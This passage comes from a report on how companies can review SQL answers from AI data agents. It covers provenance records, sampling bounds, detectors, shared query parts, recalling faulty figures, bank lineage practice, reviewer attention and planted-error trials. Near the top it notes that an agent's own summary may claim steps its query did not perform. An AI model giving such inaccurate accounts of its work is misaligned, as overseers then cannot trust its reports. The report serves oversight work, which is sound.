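|---|---|---|---|
| SQL as it ran, row counts, row-level provenance | the database or the software that runs the agent | what the system calculated, and from which data | whether the manager wanted that calculation |
| Explanation built from the SQL by fixed rules | ordinary software | what the query does, if the rules cover it | details the rules skip, such as CycleSQL's join columns |
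| Summary, stated reasons or citations | a language model | what the agent claims to have done | whether the query did it |

A reviewer can therefore rely on the captured SQL, but not on the agent's own account, to tell whether the query excluded trial customers. The account is still useful because it can reveal assumptions that the captured records don't show, such as a decision not to subtract refunds, and a manager who reads them can correct them. If the account and the SQL disagree, at least one is wrong, so the reviewer has found a problem without knowing the right answer. Even if they agree, both may contain the same misreading of the question.

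Captured records can have gaps too, for instance where an agent continues in a script that nobody has set up for capture. People may also be tempted to have another model read long records. The agent built by Souza and colleagues turns plain-language questions about captured records into queries. A reviewer who used such an agent would again depend on a generated query, which could run without an error and return the wrong rows.

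### The missing comparison

The studies differ in who used the record and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Who or what used the record | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutch and colleagues | 22 non-experts | none | ratings |
| Miao and colleagues | students repairing their own queries | students who chose not to use the tool | homework scores |
| Fan and colleagues | a trained model | explanations made without the data | accuracy of the final queries |
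| Lin and colleagues | 8 people | search results, or no supporting text | ratings |
| Yu and colleagues | an agent in training | training on tool use alone | accuracy and quality of citations |
| Dutta and Moharir | a rule-based checker | three ways of prompting | share of valid traces |

None of the studies described here gave people a mix of right and wrong answers from a data agent, with and without provenance, and compared how many wrong answers they caught. Of those from 2025 and 2026, only the one by Lin and colleagues had people review answers with provenance, and it did not measure catch rates. The claim that provenance helps reviewers catch an agent's silent errors is therefore plausible, but these studies don't test it.

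The good results with SQLucid, which shows users the rows behind each step, offer some indirect support. But SQLucid also lets users rewrite steps in ordinary language, so the study can't show how much the rows contributed.

The question about authors named Adam, on which four of ten people missed the error in the SQL, would make a good test case. Row-level provenance would have listed all 39 authors in the faulty count, including Douglas Adams. If people opened that list, more of them would probably notice a wrong name in it than a loose condition in the SQL, though they might not if the list had 39,000 names.

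## How many answers people can review: calculations and audit practice

Even a reviewer who would spot every wrong name in a list needs time to read it, and a busy data agent produces far more answers than a few people can read. Suppose a company's agents answer 10,000 questions a week and each answer takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 833 hours a week, or 21 full-time reviewers working 40 hours each.

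These inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the minutes per answer.

| Minutes per answer | Hours per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 5 |
| 5 | 833 | 21 |
| 15 | 2,500 | 63 |

Five minutes may be too little time for complicated queries. In the debugging experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, people spent a median of 5.5 minutes just understanding the task and the query.

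A company can reduce reviewers' workload by checking a random sample, checking the riskiest answers, approving shared parts of queries once, or grouping similar answers.

### Random samples

If 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no wrong answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if reviewers check such a sample and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The review takes 25 hours, and the bound is practically the same whether the sample is drawn from 10,000 answers or a million.

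The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every wrong answer. If they catch only a share c of them, and the true error rate is p, reviewers find an error in a checked answer with probability c × p, so the bound has to be divided by c. The table also covers the case where reviewers find three errors in the sample.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Upper bound, no errors found | Upper bound, three errors found |
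|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 12.8% |

If reviewers catch only half the errors, there could be almost 200 wrong answers a week even when they find none in the sample. A sample of 3,000 would cut every bound in the middle column to a tenth, but the company would still have to double the result because reviewers would miss half the errors. Even a larger sample won't reveal answers that fail to subtract refunds if none of the reviewers know that the company subtracts them.

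International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers sampling in audits of company accounts, distinguishes sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample leads to a different conclusion than a check of every item would. Non-sampling risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as when an auditor misses an error in an invoice they checked. A larger sample reduces only the sampling risk.

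The standard also requires auditors to investigate the cause of each error they find and to project errors in amounts onto everything they did not check. They may treat an error as a one-off only if they are highly certain it is one. A company that corrected the three wrong answers in its sample and did nothing else would fall well short of this standard.

Sampling measures the error rate but removes few errors, since checking 3% of the answers reaches only about 3% of the wrong ones. It can also miss errors in a small department. If the finance team receives 200 of the 10,000 answers, a sample of 300 will include about six of them.

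### Checking the riskiest answers

Reviewers find more errors per hour if they start with the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 answers are wrong and the company uses a detector like Google's synthetic execution, with its corrected catch rate of 59% and false alarm rate of 4%. The detector flags 675 answers, of which 295 are wrong. A random selection of the same size would contain about 34 wrong answers. Checking the flagged answers takes 56 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

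The agent-assisted audit of BIRD by Jin and colleagues is good evidence that this approach works with expert reviewers, though it doesn't show how many errors were missed. To estimate that number for its own detector, a company needs to review a random sample of the answers the detector did not flag. In this example, the unflagged answers include 205 wrong ones.

The choice of which answers to review should depend on the stakes as well as the likelihood of an error. An answer with a 2% chance of being wrong deserves more attention than one with a 40% chance if the first will be used to decide where 50 people work and the second only satisfies someone's curiosity. Auditors do something similar when they make an item's chance of selection proportional to its value, so that an invoice for $100,000 is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one for $1,000. For a data agent, somebody has to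 estimate the stakes, perhaps from who asked the question or whether the figure will go into a report for the board.

### Approving shared parts once

Many wrong answers share a cause. Stray spaces in one column of Spider's airport data spoiled 50 gold queries, and one misunderstanding produced the same wrong courier figure in 29 of 47 runs. Reviewing the shared part once can therefore replace many separate reviews. Allowing this is one purpose of a semantic layer, but a company can also approve joins or whole query templates without one.

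Suppose the 10,000 answers draw on 300 reusable parts (metrics, joins and templates), and two people each spend an hour reviewing every part. The initial review takes 600 hours, which is less than checking every answer for one week would take. If 5% of the parts change each week, reviewing the changed parts takes another 30 hours a week. These numbers are again only illustrative. A company whose employees ask mostly new kinds of questions would have many more parts and reuse each one less.

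Parts that are correct separately can still give a wrong answer when combined. At the example company, the join from orders to shipments is correct for counting parcels, and the sum of order amounts is correct for revenue, but a query that uses both counts order o1 twice. Reviewers would have to approve the join together with the measures that a query may add up across it. They would still need to sample whole answers, because an agent can choose an approved metric that doesn't fit the question.

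The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, introduced a comparable procedure in January 2026 after a six-month test. A bank that transfers the credit risk of a group of loans to investors may hold less capital only if its supervisor accepts that the transfer is significant. Standardised deals now go through a fast track with a common notification template, while deals with unusual features still get closer scrutiny. The ECB will check a sample of the fast-track deals afterwards, according to its annual report on its supervision in 2025. The report doesn't give an error rate for either route, so the fast track illustrates the method but doesn't prove that it catches enough errors.

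### Recalling the figures behind one faulty join

Shared parts also make it possible to correct answers that people have already received. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a template at the example company joins orders to shipments and then adds up order amounts. If the software has stored which parts each answer used, a query can find the others:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT a.answer_id, a.asked_by
FROM answers a
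JOIN answer_parts p ON p.answer_id = a.answer_id
WHERE p.part = 'orders_to_shipments';
```

This query finds only direct uses. The agent that calculated the North's share of revenue used the faulty join to build a table called paying_orders, and its later steps did not reference shipments. To find every affected figure, the software has to follow the lineage forward from the join to each table that contains its output, then to each answer that used one of those tables.

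Not every answer it finds will be wrong.

| Answer for paying customers | How it depends on the join | Original figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the North | directly | 250 | 150 |
| Revenue in the South | directly | 120 | 120 |
| North's share of revenue | through paying_orders | 68% | 56% |
| Parcels sent to the North | directly | 3 | 3 |

The company could withdraw all four figures at once, recalculate them, and then tell the people who received the two wrong ones. Recalculation is harder if the data has changed since, because a new order can alter a total even when the old query was right. Running the old and corrected queries on the same data, ideally a stored copy of the original, separates the effect of the faulty join from that of new orders.

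A company can recall a wrong answer only as far as its lineage records trace it. If the manager has pasted 250 into a presentation, the records end with the manager, who has to pass on the correction. Column lineage would be enough to find the answers that might be affected in this example, so a company doesn't need the much larger row-level records for every answer.

### How well banks trace their figures

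Large banks have had strong reasons to build such records. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not reliably add up their risks across the group. In January 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of the 14 principles apply to the most important banks, which had three years to comply, and the other three apply to supervisors (Kutler, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, 2026).

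The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covers 31 of the world's largest banks, based on data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with every principle. Supervisors rated each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle, and most ratings were at least 3, meaning that at most minor work remained. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports had fallen since 2019, though stricter inspections may explain part of the decline.

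Several banks lacked complete data lineage and common definitions, which made it harder to detect faulty data. The report's case studies include some remedies. One bank assigned an owner to each piece of data along its whole route, so that anyone unsure what a figure means knows whom to ask. The owner also has to fix any fault. Another bank listed all its internal risk reports with their sources and scored them to decide which to repair first.

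Newer findings are similar. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, still describes lineage as a challenge. Banks have old systems and scattered data, the routes data takes keep changing, and the records take a lot of work to maintain. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) call progress slow and report no improvement in the banks' average score for risk data. In its annual report on 2025, the ECB credits banks with gradual progress over three years but says inspections still found weaknesses that affected data accuracy. It can impose penalty payments on banks that don't act. These assessments are recent but not the latest, since the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) came out on November 19, 2026.

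The ratings measure how well a bank follows the principles, not what share of its figures it can trace or how long tracing takes, so they are only indirect evidence about recall. Still, they suggest that a company should not assume its lineage is complete just because it has bought software to record it.

The software that runs a data agent can store every query automatically, so the last step from source data to answer is easier to record than it was for an old bank report. The earlier steps are harder to record, because the tables come from older systems and spreadsheets that people edit by hand. The Basel Committee advises more caution with figures from sources that have known gaps, and a company could follow this advice by having reviewers check answers from such sources more often.

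The newsletter also suggests that banks should produce unscheduled reports in calm times to test whether they could do so in a crisis. A company could similarly practise recall by picking a join at random and timing the search for every answer that depends on it.

### Grouping answers by their provenance

Two correct answers about revenue from paying customers can involve different orders and still have the same structure, with one customer and one order in each term of the provenance. Software could replace each label with its table's name, check whether any order appears twice, and group answers with the same pattern.

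Imagine that the example company has received 120 answers about revenue from paying customers in various regions and months:

| Pattern behind the total | Answers | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| customer · order, each order once | 114 | a few examples |
| customer · order · shipment, some orders twice | 4 | all four |
| customer · order, some customers on a trial | 2 | both |

A reviewer could check this table in minutes and would find both the fan-out and the missing filter. The reviewer also has to check the large group, because an error that every answer shares doesn't stand out. If the finance department subtracts refunds but the agent never does, all 120 answers lack the refund term.

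Some unusual answers will be correct, because provenance depends on how the agent writes its SQL. None of the provenance studies described earlier tested this kind of grouping on an agent's answers, so there is much less evidence for it than for sampling or detectors.

### Attention when errors are rare

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

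Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among professionals in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same set in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

People who check an agent's answers probably also miss a larger share of the wrong ones when nearly every answer is right. These percentages don't apply directly, though, because looking for a shape in an image is a different task from deciding whether a total is right.

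People also rely on a machine's suggestion even when they could have done better alone. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, an automated aid failed to announce some events that the instruments showed. Participants with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while those without it responded to 97%. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

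Reviewers can be swayed by seeing the agent's answer or by knowing that a detector did not flag it. When they check a random sample, they should not see whether the detector flagged each answer. An analyst can also work out the figure before looking at the agent's. This takes longer than reading a finished query, but a few hundred such checks are feasible even where 10,000 are not.

### Planting errors to measure catch rates

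A company can run a seeded-error trial on its reviewers by adding known wrong answers to their queue. Airports test screeners in the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then reveals that the weapon was not real.

For a data agent, an analyst could create natural-looking wrong answers by taking queries known to be right, removing a filter, adding an unneeded join or replacing a column with a similar one, and then running the altered queries. Errors the company has already found are even better, because an agent really made them. The queue also needs answers that analysts have confirmed, so that the company can measure false alarms. The planted answers must go only to reviewers, because a manager who saw them might act on them.

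If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69%. The company can then correct the error rate estimated from its random sample by dividing it by the catch rate. If reviewers found three errors in 300 answers, the estimate rises from 1% to 1.7%.

The correction is too small if the planted errors are easier to notice than real ones. Analysts can plant a missing filter in a minute, but not an error that comes from a misunderstanding they share. Planting many errors also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more attentive during the test. If so, that would be a good reason to keep planting them after the test ends.

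### One week of answers

This example combines these methods over a week with 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. The detector again catches 59% of wrong answers and flags 4% of right ones. Reviewers check every flagged answer and a random 300 of the others, and they catch 70% of the errors they see. The 70% is an assumption. It is close to the rough estimate for people who used SQLucid and is probably too high for everyday work.

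| Step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Delivered by the agents | 500 |
| Flagged by the detector | 295 |
| Caught by reviewers among the flagged answers | 207 |
| Caught by reviewers in the random sample | 5 |
| Remaining | 289 |

The review takes 81 hours, slightly more than two people can do. It removes 42% of the errors and leaves 2.9% of all answers wrong. Checking all 10,000 answers at the same catch rate would take 833 hours and still leave 150 errors.

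The next table changes one input at a time. Each failure rate falls by half, and the last row doubles the sample.

| Change | Errors remaining | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | 81 |
| Agents wrong 2.5% of the time instead of 5% | 144 | 70 |
| Detector misses 20.5% of errors instead of 41% | 219 | 90 |
| Reviewers miss 15% of errors instead of 30% | 244 | 81 |
| Detector flags 2% of right answers instead of 4% | 289 | 65 |
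| Random sample of 600 instead of 300 | 284 | 106 |

The agents' own error rate matters most, which is a strong reason to review the parts that many answers share, such as joins. Reviewing these can prevent errors instead of catching them one by one. If one faulty join had caused 150 of the 500 wrong answers, fixing it before the week began would have left 202 errors instead of 289, a larger improvement than halving the detector's misses.

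The example assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in the flagged answers and the random sample, which is unlikely. About 44% of the flagged answers are wrong, but only 2.2% of the others are, so reviewers' attention is most likely to slip on the random sample. The errors in that sample are also the ones that the detector missed.

If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors in that sample, they would badly underestimate how many wrong answers the detector passed. They would find 2.6 errors on average, which suggests about 82 wrong answers, when there are really 205. The missed errors would hardly change the number of wrong answers remaining, because the sample contains fewer than seven. The company could measure the 40% catch rate by planting errors in the same sample, and dividing 82 by 0.4 gives 205 again. A single week's count of two or three errors is too small for a precise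 estimate, so the company would have to combine results from many weeks.
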